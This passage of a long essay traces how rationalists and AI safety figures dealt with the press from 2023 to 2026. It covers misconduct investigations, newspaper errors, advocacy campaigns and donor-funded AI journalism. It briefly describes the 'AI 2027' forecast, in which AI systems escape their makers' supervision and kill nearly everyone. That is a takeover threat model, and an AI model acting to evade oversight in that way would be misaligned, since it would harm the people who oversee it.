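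The result also depends more on the worst outcome than on how often something goes wrong. The LessWrong writer had two quotations mangled in about ten conversations, which suggests a failure rate of 20%. But if each failure does only 2 units of harm, the expected loss is 0.4 against a gain of 0.8, and he should keep talking to reporters. Grace's experience suggests a failure rate of about 1% or less. At 1%, the expected loss is only 0.2 even if a failure does 20 units of harm. People who expect a disaster like Alexander's will refuse to talk at odds that Grace would accept, and both can be reasoning correctly.

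A single total also doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. An interview about AI risk that goes well mostly benefits the public or the cause, but the speaker may lose a job or a reputation if it goes badly. Researchers who think only of themselves will therefore refuse some interviews that their colleagues would want them to give. A bad interview can also harm other people. CEA's guide warned that interviews could leave readers with a misunderstanding or a bad impression of the whole movement.

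### How many people actually refuse

Nobody seems to have surveyed rationalists or AI safety researchers about whether they turn down interviews. The evidence that many do is testimony, though it comes from people who disagree about almost everything else. Aaronson knew of several refusals in 2020 but named no one. Davis reported the warnings in his circle. The LessWrong writer said journalists' reputation among technology people and rationalists was so bad that it was hard to convey, and that many people thought him careless or naive despite his precautions. Grace, who likes journalists, said the view that they are dangerous was common around her. The AI reporter said many people in AI safety felt unprepared to talk to the press.

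In a case described on the Effective Altruism Forum, a journalist wanted to visit a house where a group of effective altruists lived, and they replied that all the residents had agreed not to receive visitors. The next morning the journalist wrote back that he was already on his way and his editor wanted the article that week. Someone the owner consulted doubted that they should cooperate, partly because of a CEA document and partly because of experience with reporters, but was unsure. *Revisiting EA's media policy*, which argues that the movement's reasons for avoiding the mass media are weak, originally linked one such decision to CEA's policy. A later correction said that the advice had come mostly from an individual's own experience. It added that CEA had published articles discouraging interviews but, as far as anyone knew, had not pressured people to refuse them.

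One weakness of this testimony is that it comes from people who care enough about the subject to write about it, and most of those who describe the reluctance talk to reporters themselves. The nearest thing to a poll was a LessWrong thread in May 2025, where readers were invited to name journalists they would give quotations to and to vote on one another's suggestions. It drew 33 comments. One participant could name two journalists, neither of whom worked in English, and another thought that ordinary people should never talk to the press. So few comments from volunteers cannot show how common either opinion was, and votes on whether a journalist is trustworthy do not record whether anyone declined to talk to a reporter.

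Distrust of journalists is also common outside this community. In December 2025 the programmer Willison quoted an Associated Press report on a survey of teenagers. More than half believed that journalists regularly do unethical things such as making up details or quotations, and fewer than a third believed that reporters correct their errors. Alexander, who thinks the press very rarely makes things up, is unusually trusting by comparison. Rationalists may still refuse interviews more often than other people do, but this survey can't be used to check that, since most teenagers are never asked for one.

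## 2023 to 2025: reporters investigate the community itself

Most of the advice about interviews concerned reporters who wanted an expert to explain an idea. From early 2023, some reporters were asking how people in the community treated one another, where its money came from and whom it invited to its events. General readers can judge these subjects more easily than an argument about superintelligence, and outsiders can sometimes check the facts.

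### Seven women and an unnamed leader

In February 2023 TIME magazine published the accounts of seven women connected to effective altruism, who described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Its reporter had interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Many of the women asked for anonymity because a few people controlled the best jobs and opportunities in the movement, and many also asked the magazine not to name the men. The magazine checked the women's accounts with others involved, with people the women had told soon afterwards, and against messages and documents from the time.

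The women partly blamed the movement itself. Its members were mostly men, who often worked, lived and slept with other members. Several women said that older men with influence over careers used the popularity of polyamory to recruit younger women. Julia Wise, who handled such complaints at CEA, said in an interview that she received about 20 a year, some about uncomfortable comments and some much more serious. She doubted that anyone could separate the movement's problems from those of the Bay Area or of society in general.

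The article's most memorable evidence is a document from a shared house in San Francisco, where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. Two women had accused a man who helped run the house of sexual misconduct, which he denied, and the residents discussed in writing what to do. One of them estimated that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and concluded that the chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible" was between 27% and 96%. The arithmetic works for 31 housemates (1 − 0.99³¹ is about 27% and 1 − 0.9³¹ is about 96%), but it gives the chance that at least one of 31 people picked at random is guilty, and the residents had to decide about one man whom two women had accused. One bad calculation is weak evidence about a whole movement, but it illustrates a complaint made by several of the women in the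 article, that people used the language of reason to avoid dealing with what had happened to them.

Another of the unnamed men was an "influential figure". A woman said that he had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, that she was surprised to find she was expected to stay at his home, and that he had made an explicit sexual remark to her. The man was Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose model of awareness and inclination had helped to make CEA wary of the mass media. Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues, who then formed the board of Effective Ventures UK, one of CEA's two parent charities, said that the woman had reported the incident to Wise in 2021, when Cotton-Barratt was already on the board. They said that Wise told the board shortly after the article came out that it was about Cotton-Barratt, who resigned on 11 February 2023.

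Wise had responded to the report in 2021 by speaking to Cotton-Barratt and several of his colleagues, and the woman had thanked her for her help. But when a reader asked whether anyone would have investigated him without the article, Wise replied that she hoped she would eventually have told the board, but that she might not have. She wrote that the article had made her realise she hadn't dealt with everything properly.

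CEA's parent charities hired a law firm to investigate, and their boards published their conclusions in 2024. They found that Cotton-Barratt had on multiple occasions expressed romantic or sexual interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, that some of this happened after Wise had told him such behaviour was inappropriate, and that in at least one case he had ignored a request to stop making contact. He said the last finding confused him, but he accepted that the overall impression was broadly accurate and apologised. The boards banned him from their activities for two years from his resignation.

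They also criticized Wise's team, though they thought its mistakes were unintentional. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, the team had no clear policy on when to inform the boards, and few people checked her decisions. The boards kept the investigators' full report private to protect the women who had given evidence, and warned readers to change their opinions less than they would if they had all the details. Still, a magazine had exposed a failure that insiders had partly known about for well over a year and had not fixed.

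Cotton-Barratt disputed the article's emphasis more than its facts. He said that he and the woman had been friends experimenting with being unusually frank, that he had recommended her for the job but had no say in the decision, and that finding people for jobs was not yet part of his role. He did not claim that she had told the magazine anything inaccurate. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who compared the two accounts phrase by phrase thought the description of his role was slightly wrong, because he held no official post of that kind at the time, but noted that he seemed to be doing the work unofficially.

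Wise's colleagues had a better complaint, which they made in a long comment on the Forum about the other cases. They had decided about a year earlier not to admit the man from the San Francisco house to any more of CEA's conferences. They thought another of the accused was probably someone they had banned almost five years earlier, who had since become a critic of the movement. They had never heard of two of the other cases. TIME did not mention these bans, though doing so would have given readers a fairer idea of how the movement dealt with accusations.

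CEA might have got some of this into the article by supplying it before publication. But the women had asked for the men's names to be kept out, and even afterwards Wise's colleagues were not sure who all of them were. Complete openness on the most serious point would have made the story worse for CEA, because the reporter would have learned that Wise had not told the full board about one of its members.

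Leaving out the names protected the women but made the article harder for readers to use. One effective altruist recalled being horrified by the paragraph about the influential figure, hoping that he was less central than it implied, and then assuming so until the resignation. In 2020 Alexander's supporters had argued that the Times should leave out a name when printing it would do more harm than good. TIME left out names to protect people who feared retaliation, and a few readers complained that they could not tell whom the article was about.

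The article exposed a case that the movement's own system had mishandled, but the reaction also made some of the people that system was meant to protect less willing to report misconduct to it. Two women wrote anonymously on the Forum that the criticism of Cotton-Barratt was out of proportion to what he had done. One said she no longer felt safe and might leave. The other said there was "no way in hell" she would now report anything to Wise's team. Someone else who had spoken to the magazine later wrote that the more thoughtful Forum posts had made a distressing interview more worthwhile.

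### The same dinner under two labels

Bloomberg's article followed in March 2023 and was mainly about the rationalists. It described sexual harassment and abuse among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers as "distressingly common". Its reporter interviewed eight women, five of whom said that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Three of the named women had also appeared in TIME, so the two articles' counts of seven and eight sources overlap.

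One of the three told both publications about a dinner she had at 22 with a much older man, who defended sexual relationships between adults and minors. TIME described him as a prominent man in AI research with a connection to effective altruism, and Bloomberg as a startup founder in the rationalist sphere. Both descriptions may be true, but they made the dinner evidence about effective altruism in TIME and about rationalists in Bloomberg. Readers in each movement noticed this and blamed the other. When someone on LessWrong suggested that a discussion of the Bloomberg article might belong on the Effective Altruism Forum, an effective altruist replied, "please don't try and pin this on us."

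Many readers in both groups asked whether their community was any worse than comparable ones. Neither article included the data to answer this, because neither had a rate of harm for effective altruists or rationalists, or for a similar group of young people in technology. Kelsey Piper's advice to Metz, to test such claims by counting, applies here too. The number of women who came forward is also a poor estimate of the number harmed because, as one Forum reader pointed out, many victims tell nobody, and others would not want strangers online to pick over their story.

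Another reader, on LessWrong, wrote that the comparison matters to a woman deciding whether to go to rationalist parties, because she needs to know whether they are riskier than the parties she would otherwise attend. It doesn't matter to someone who runs an organisation, who should try to prevent abuse whatever happens elsewhere. Someone who suspects that rationalists' beliefs about AI cause the problem should first establish that abuse is more common among rationalists than elsewhere, since otherwise there is no difference to explain.

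That last argument bears directly on Bloomberg's boldest claim, that people used the prospect of an AI catastrophe to excuse abuse. One woman told the reporter that others had called her allegations harmful to AI safety. Another said that her peers dismissed stories of misconduct by male leaders as minor flaws compared with the end of the world. Such testimony can show why particular people looked away, even if abuse was no more frequent than elsewhere, but not how many people reasoned like this or whether they would have found a different excuse in another line of work.

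The article did have one supporting document. In 2018 two people accused a volunteer at CFAR, the workshop organisation, of abusing them during relationships with him. They had both been 19, and he was about twice their age. CFAR had looked into earlier claims against him, and its committee now circulated a summary that largely cleared him and called him "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy". After an outcry, CFAR apologised for a "terribly inadequate" response, disbanded the committee and banned him from its events. He did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

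This is quite good evidence that his usefulness to the cause had counted in his favour. It is also evidence that other people in the community successfully objected about five years before Bloomberg wrote about it. Some readers complained that the article presented old cases as if nobody had acted on them, but in this case it reported both the apology and the ban. CFAR's president later conceded that the organisation had made many bad mistakes before and after this one, and that adults at its events should not expect reliable vetting.

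Bloomberg also reported that a former MIRI researcher had spent three weeks in hospital in 2017 with delusions that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. Her job had sometimes involved imagining the worst suffering an AI could inflict, and she thought this had contributed to her breakdown. The article included her acknowledgment that she had taken psychedelics for therapeutic reasons. Several people in her circle had similar episodes, and two died by suicide. With so few cases, it is impossible to separate the effects of frightening ideas from those of drugs, overwork or illness, but an employer should still take such cases seriously.

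The researcher had first told this story herself, on LessWrong, so the rationalists' habit of discussing their failures in public gave a reporter some of her best material. One LessWrong user, who was considering writing a full history of abuse in the community, thought that others had not done so mainly because they feared that hostile articles would use their words "as ammunition". The user thought that articles like Bloomberg's made this problem worse, but was not confident of it. Another user agreed that the danger was real but still thought that an honest community should publish. One reader found the article horrifying and the dismissive comments under it worse, and decided that organisations linked to effective altruism were probably unsafe to work for.

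If the community had cooperated more fully, the Bloomberg article would probably have included more dates and outcomes, and perhaps made it clearer who still belonged to the community and who had been thrown out. The central accusations would have remained, because they came from women who had lived in the community.

### The Guardian's errors and the guest list

Lighthaven, formerly a hotel called the Rose Garden Inn, is a venue in Berkeley for conferences and other rationalist gatherings. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, runs it. In June 2024 The Guardian published an article about the venue headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back". The article covered both a dispute over money from Bankman-Fried's bankrupt exchange and Manifest, a conference on prediction markets that had just taken place at Lighthaven.

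The article contained several mistakes. Quillette (2024), a magazine openly hostile to the article, reported that the reporters had misunderstood what Manifund, a funding website, is for, though its homepage explains this. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, listed more errors on Twitter. He said that he was not the registered agent of the company that owned Lighthaven, that this company belonged to CFAR, not Lightcone, and that no FTX money had gone into the purchase. People immediately told the reporters, their editor and the newspaper about the errors. According to Quillette, the corrections took nearly two days.

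The Guardian also wrote that Habryka did not respond to a request for comment, but he said he never received one. Both could be true, since an email can get lost, and Habryka can't fairly be blamed for refusing to cooperate if he did not know that anyone had asked. This is the investigative story that a short conversation would most obviously have improved. Habryka was easy to find on public forums, and if his account is right, a second attempt to reach him would have spared the newspaper a good deal of embarrassment.

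The corrected facts were also awkward for Lightcone. According to the court filings described in Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, FTX sent CFAR 14 wire transfers totalling $2.9 million during part of 2022, and approved a $1.5 million grant to Lightcone that October. The filings also describe a further $1 million as a deposit for the Rose Garden Inn, which FTX's trustees called an unpaid loan, so Habryka's denial about the purchase was in dispute. The trustees said that CFAR ignored them for months in 2023 and answered only after they went to court. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and one of the article's critics objected that it did not present them as such. Still, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was surely right that an ongoing lawsuit over millions of dollars mattered more than the name of a registered agent.

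The rest of the article was about the speakers and guests at Manifest. One was Richard Hanania, who had written that the United States needed more policing, incarceration and surveillance of Black people. The Guardian described other guests' connections to white nationalist publications or to eugenics, and quoted a Yale professor who saw "subtle but unmistakable" ties between Silicon Valley investors, effective altruism and a new eugenics. Habryka's list of errors did not cover these passages. He said he had corrected only what anyone could easily verify. He thought nearly everything the article said about Lightcone was wrong in other ways too, but preferred to argue about that a week or two later, when fewer angry people would be looking for a side to take.

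The conference's organisers can fairly be held accountable for whom they invited. Lightcone is answerable for the smaller decision to let them use the building. Bankman-Fried, whom the headline names first, had no part in either decision. FTX had collapsed some 19 months before the conference, so he cannot have given money to bring these guests to Berkeley. The headline linked him to the guests through the building, and that inference would have been just as weak if the building's ownership had been reported accurately.

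Many rationalists objected to the method. A critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that the article mentioned Alexander's attendance and linked to Metz's 2021 piece about him. One newspaper had used another's contested article as background, and a reader who followed the link would have found the two sentences about Charles Murray without Alexander's reply.

But other people in the community thought the objections were too convenient. One effective altruist complained that almost all the discussion on Twitter was about the mistakes and almost none about the guests, and wanted Hanania kept well away from the movement. A commenter on LessWrong, who had hoped for some introspection, advised people of colour to run. Habryka said that Manifest invited people for being popular, but that actual racism would have kept a writer off the guest list at his own event, LessOnline. A LessWrong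 user replied that such discussions never go well and that it was mostly better not to have them.

The Guardian's carelessness probably hardened attitudes as much as its hostility did. People who already believed that journalists invent things could point to a published correction, which critics of the Times did not have in 2021. The mistakes also gave the community a reason to put off deciding whom it wanted at its events, though correcting them could not have settled that question.

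### The Zizians, and Metz again

In January 2025 a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont. Investigators connected the people in the car to earlier killings in California and Pennsylvania and to the Zizians, a small group around a blogger who had attended CFAR's workshops. Prosecutors soon charged several people linked to the group with offences ranging from trespassing to murder. Reporters worked from police and court records, the blog, and interviews with people who had known the members.

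The group's ideas drew on arguments about decision theory and AI that its members had encountered in the rationalist community, and reporters had good reason to mention this. But the group had broken with the community years earlier. In 2019 police arrested several members after a protest outside a CFAR gathering, and some rationalists had published warnings about the group long before the shooting. An article that mentions the workshops but not the break gives readers a false impression of the group's ties to the community.

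This time, rationalists who had known the Zizians gave interviews under their own names, despite years of advice to avoid reporters. They had an obvious motive, since silence would have left others to decide how closely they resembled the accused. Their help let reporters explain the quarrel between the rationalists and the Zizians. Headline writers could still describe the Zizians as a cult that had come out of the rationalist movement, which was roughly accurate.

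Metz returned to the subject in August 2025 with a Times article, "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", which described Lighthaven and presented the rationalists' beliefs about AI as something close to a faith. The comparison is old, and many rationalists have made it themselves, half joking, about their rituals and their talk of the end of the world. It is also much harder to correct than a factual error about who owns a hotel. Even if the community resembles a religion, with founding texts, shared houses and a prophecy, its predictions about AI could still be true.

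Interviews might have given Metz better examples, or a good sceptic to quote against his comparison, but no source could have supplied a single fact that refuted it. The people who had warned their friends about him in 2024 were unlikely to change their minds. Readers who knew little about AI could also take the word "religion" as a reason to discount a warning without examining it, an inference commentators drew far more openly in 2026.

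## 2023 to 2025: AI safety groups seek coverage and pay for journalism

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two months later the chatbot had 100 million monthly users. An essay on Yudkowsky in the magazine Arc said the world seemed to be catching up with his eccentric vision. Editors now wanted articles about AI. People in AI safety circles still worried that publicity would garble their argument, but many began to worry more that governments and voters would decide without hearing it. Over the next three years, several groups sought coverage, mostly in forms that let them choose their own words. Donors who shared their fears also paid for reporters, and promised not to interfere with their work.

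### An article and a sentence

In November 2022 Yudkowsky was telling effective altruists not to talk to reporters, and four months later he published an opinion article in TIME. An opinion article lets someone who distrusts reporters write everything himself except, usually, the headline. Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI, which asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. He did not sign it because he thought it asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

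The next day a Fox News reporter read Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die to the White House press secretary, which drew laughter. Long afterwards, the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted his line about an airstrike in *The False Balance of The AI Doc*, a column for the website Techdirt, to remind readers who he was. She added that his later book proposed that governments "must bomb labs suspected of developing AI". This makes bombing sound like a first response to suspicion rather than a last resort for enforcing a treaty. But Yudkowsky had chosen the word "airstrike" himself, and he could hardly expect readers to remember his article's paragraph about chip registration instead.

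In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At 22 words, it gave potential signatories less to object to than a long letter would have. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the Times that it was a "coming-out" for people who had voiced such worries only in private.

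The statement was short enough to quote in full, and news organisations around the world generally reported it accurately. The subject was already getting attention from the press and government. GreaterWrong's *Journalism*, an index of LessWrong posts, lists a transcript of an NBC Nightly News segment that March about an AI "race to recklessness", and a British government notice from six days before the statement, which recorded that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had discussed "existential threats" with the heads of three AI companies.

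The statement was too short to give reasons, so readers had to judge it by who had signed it, and several of the best-known signatories were selling AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the columnist Brian Merchant's argument that a company gains from such alarm because customers will pay for a product that seems frighteningly powerful. That suspicion is reasonable in the case of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but it poorly explains why Hinton signed, since he had just left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers.

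Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had spent most of its existence on technical research, but now made communications one of its main activities. In a strategy published in May 2024, its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, said the goal was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff, and intended to be blunt with them. Vaughan had feared that the mass media would lose detail. MIRI's demand to stop had little detail to lose, although the reasons for it had plenty. Few reporters took notice of the strategy, since a strategy document is not news. The main test of the approach was a book published in September 2025.

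### Leaked contracts and a forecast

The reporting that changed a company's behaviour fastest came from former employees and a journalist who understood their concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement and discussed this on LessWrong. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, worth millions of dollars for some.

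Altman replied that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. A few days later Piper published leaked documents, including company papers signed by Altman that allowed the shares to be taken back. OpenAI then told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise.

Piper's sources probably found it easier to trust her than Metz because she was a rationalist. Readers could look at the contracts themselves, so they did not need to trust either reporter. They also did not need an opinion about superintelligence to see why a company that said it was building a dangerous technology should not silence its former employees. Those employees wanted permission to speak and got it within about a week, but the articles included much less about what they were afraid of.

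Kokotajlo then founded a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, which released "AI 2027" on 3 April 2025. "AI 2027" describes, month by month, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become too capable for their makers to supervise. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone. The group wanted to give officials and the public something concrete to argue with. Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

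The Times covered the launch the same day in an article by its technology columnist Kevin Roose. Alexander, who had deleted his blog less than five years earlier to keep his name out of the paper, was now helping with a project that welcomed its attention. Roose took the forecast seriously without endorsing it, and quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought it had no grounding in scientific evidence. Kokotajlo also gave a long interview to the Times columnist Ross Douthat. The forecasting group had only a handful of staff, but in May Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read its scenario.

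The authors, not a copy editor, had chosen the title, but many readers still took it for a deadline. Some of the authors thought the decisive advances would probably come later than 2027.

### The reporters donors pay for

Donors had begun paying for sympathetic journalism well before ChatGPT. Vox launched Future Perfect in 2018 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, to cover subjects effective altruists care about, such as global poverty, factory farming and threats to humanity's survival. Piper was one of its first writers. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation awarded the section a grant for a reporting project, which Vox put on hold when FTX collapsed. That November Piper published her messages with Bankman-Fried, in which he disparaged regulators and much of his own talk about ethics, and Vox disclosed the grant alongside them. The article was among the most damaging to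 him. Piper was not protecting a donor, though FTX was already bankrupt and Vox could expect no more money from him.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism works on a larger scale. Cillian Crosson founded it in 2022 after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new charities. Fellows take a three-month course in AI and journalism, then work for nine months as reporters at an outside news organisation while Tarbell pays them. The pay is good for a field that has been losing jobs for two decades. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists current pay of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience.

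In a September 2025 appeal for donations, the Tarbell Center reported 25 placements of early-career journalists. It had also funded more than 25 individual reporting projects, with grants of $1,000 to $15,000, and paid for three senior writers, one of them a former Times technology correspondent, to spend time studying AI. TIME, Bloomberg and The Guardian have all hosted fellows. All three had published investigations of effective altruists or rationalists in 2023 and 2024, so such coverage evidently did not disqualify a newsroom from hosting fellows.

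Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records that Tarbell received $25,993,457 from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving. This foundation, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is the largest funder in effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave $2.11 million, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000. Civictech.guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists ACX Grants, the programme Alexander runs through Astral Codex Ten, as a funder in 2024.

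In its appeal to donors, Tarbell argues that newsrooms cannot afford slow investigations of AI companies and their lobbying, and that someone has to check whether the companies keep their voluntary safety promises. It also sees a problem in how many journalists are sceptical that AI could transform society within 20 years or threaten it on a large scale, and it believes few of them have looked closely at the evidence. The centre wants the press to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change, and in 2025 it hoped to support 10,000 articles by 2030.

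Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing laboratory Apollo Research and has been a source for Tarbell fellows, thinks their training works. He wrote on Tarbell's fundraising page that fellows often asked better questions than their senior colleagues. He meant that they had read the paper, pressed him on the limits of the work, and made fewer factual errors than the average journalist he spoke to, not that they agreed with him. Hobbhahn was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time, so he was hardly a disinterested judge, but the habits he describes would address what scientists most often complain about, the hurried technical paragraph. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing charities for possible donors in November 2025, was less enthusiastic. He thought Tarbell had supported at least one person who went on to do good work, but doubted whether the field needed much more investment, since he never ran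 short of technology reporting to read.

Tarbell also publishes a newsletter, Transformer, which had about 6,000 subscribers in September 2025. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, edits it. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* opens with the view that AI may soon reshape society radically and may carry risks on the same scale. Transformer's funders have no say in what it covers and do not see articles in advance. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they write about, and the newsletter discloses the connection whenever it reports on a funder.

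Transformer follows the usual newsroom rules for sources, including the refusal to let interviewees approve their quotations. These rules annoyed many people on LessWrong, and some complained that they served only the press, yet Transformer, which comes from their own circles, chose to keep them. Its disclosure rule is less reassuring because it covers romantic and financial ties but not friendships. In a field this small, where people share houses, employers and funders, a friendship can matter more than a few hundred dollars of stock.

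### Complaints about the money

In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had taken legal action against several nonprofits that had criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter and had received money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the article. OpenAI did not object to the reporting itself. NBC added a disclosure and did not retract the article.

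NBC responded correctly, and OpenAI was right to raise the matter. The institute's contribution is less than 1% of what Tarbell has received, and nobody has produced any evidence that it affected the reporting. But readers would want to know that a group portrayed as the victim of a powerful company had helped fund the reporter's salary, and NBC should have said so on publication, before OpenAI had to point it out. Crosson found it "telling" that OpenAI had attacked the reporter's funding rather than the facts. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy instead of examining its own conduct. People familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that the fellows answered to the newsroom's editors and not to Tarbell, but they would not discuss the subject on the record.

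Tani thought the fellows had done interesting work, including articles critical of OpenAI and Anthropic. But he advised editors to be wary of accepting reporters paid by an outside group with a view on the story, at a time when few people trust the press. His employer, Semafor, had briefly taken a fellow that year and ended the arrangement without publishing anything.

The conservative Washington Examiner tried to show that the money tilts coverage. Its article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' work and found AI safety and regulation among their most frequent topics, though it conceded that a handful of pieces described AI's benefits. But it did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who also write a great deal about regulation and harm, so the tally cannot show what effect the money had. Its list of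 suspicious subjects is also very broad, including deepfakes, cheating, biased models and data centres' electricity use. Many people who write about those subjects think fears of extinction are a distraction from them.

The Examiner had a stronger argument about jobs. NBC announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after it had taken on a fellow whose salary it did not have to pay. Tarbell can affect the news without suggesting headlines, because a newsroom that can afford three technology reporters and gets a fourth free, trained to cover the risks of AI, will publish more about those risks. Crosson's assurance that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" is probably true, but Tarbell still influences coverage by choosing the beat and by selecting and training the candidates. It also tells its donors that it wants journalists to feel more urgency, so they have reason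 to expect their money to affect coverage.

Tarbell's fellows correct a bias in coverage if newsrooms were neglecting an important subject because they were short of money, but they create one if the danger from AI is imaginary. People who disagree about AI risk will therefore disagree about Tarbell, however good its firewalls are, and counting articles will not settle the disagreement. Checking the articles for errors would be more useful, and neither OpenAI nor the Examiner pointed to a mistake in the fellows' reporting.

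The sums have since grown. In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give at least $10 million directly to newsrooms by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the first recipients as an NPR team that covers power and influence ($250,000) and "Machine Gods", a show by Roose and Casey Newton made in partnership with NPR ($480,000). Crosson described two firewalls, one between the donors and the centre and one between the centre and the newsrooms. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the centre also names every donor above $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support, though the NBC article had already shown that a request is weaker than a requirement.

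According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), the hosts have "always resisted being doomer journalists" and think that coverage with room only for panic leaves people hopeless. They do not sound like hired alarmists, but they gave much of their second episode to two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. Tarbell can be selective about its funding. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 that it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who used to run FTX's sister trading firm.

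Critics changed their account of the donors' motives. In 2025 the Examiner described the donors as sceptical of AI. A year later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier 2026), in the same newspaper, presented them as friends of an AI company. The two descriptions are compatible, since Moskovitz fears the technology and was also an early investor in Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful laboratory. A donor in that position could gain if reporters frightened the public about Anthropic's rivals.

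This suspicion reached the Times in November 2026, when the paper hired the writer Jasmine Sun for its opinion pages. The day after announcing the hire, as Anthropic priced its initial public offering, the Times ran her essay on what the company's employees believe. 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a complaint by the American website ZeroHedge that the Times did not tell readers about her earlier funding. Sun had received $50,000 that year from a residency at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation whose Anthropic shares were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. Tarbell had also paid for some of her work, but Crosson answered that the grant was for an August article on data centres, which had disclosed it. Omidyar Network said that its resident reporters had full editorial freedom. There was no direct evidence that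 any investor had influenced the essay, but the Times should still have included a sentence disclosing the residency.

The same report repeats a Fox News estimate that Coefficient Giving had given Tarbell more than $4.7 million. Manifund's database lists $23.1 million. Fox may have used an older list of grants. Critics who seek to portray the donors as powerful have been citing the much smaller figure.

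AI companies also pay for journalism. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft put up $10 million, half in cash and half in credits for their software, for a Lenfest Institute programme that places AI specialists in local newsrooms. These fellows work on tools and business projects (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*, 2024). They do not report on AI companies, so the conflict of interest is less direct than in the NBC case, though a newspaper that comes to depend on a company's software and money may hesitate to offend it. OpenAI alone added another $10 million in September 2026 (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, 2026).

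Other funders of journalism think this money pushes coverage in the wrong direction. The Pulitzer Center, which gives reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate AI's present effects, complained in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* that Big Tech was "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting stories about extinction. OpenAI's defenders, by contrast, believe that talk of extinction is used to attack the industry.

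### A bestseller and a withdrawn invitation

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, following the institute's blunt strategy. They wanted to cause enough public alarm to make an international ban politically possible, and they gave the book a title as crude as any headline. They promoted it energetically, including at a $36 evening with Soares in San Francisco. The event's description on Gary's Guide, a listing of technology events, began with the 2023 extinction statement. The book became a Times bestseller and received far more reviews than most books about AI.

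Reviewers disagreed over whether to discuss Yudkowsky himself or only the book's argument. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* opens by declining to discuss the author or the cultural moment, on the grounds that if a book claims everyone is going to die, all that matters is whether it is right. In the New Statesman, Watkins's *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (2025) began with Yudkowsky's blogging and fan fiction, joked that Soares's contribution had been to curb his co-author's wordiness, and attributed the whole theory to an obsession with death. Frank had mixed ideas and personalities in much the same way in Harper's ten years earlier, but he had also explained the argument about indifferent machines. Critics have questioned The Argument's independence because it received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025, though the money was for journalism about economic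 growth. The Examiner counted The Argument's favourable review as part of the pattern.

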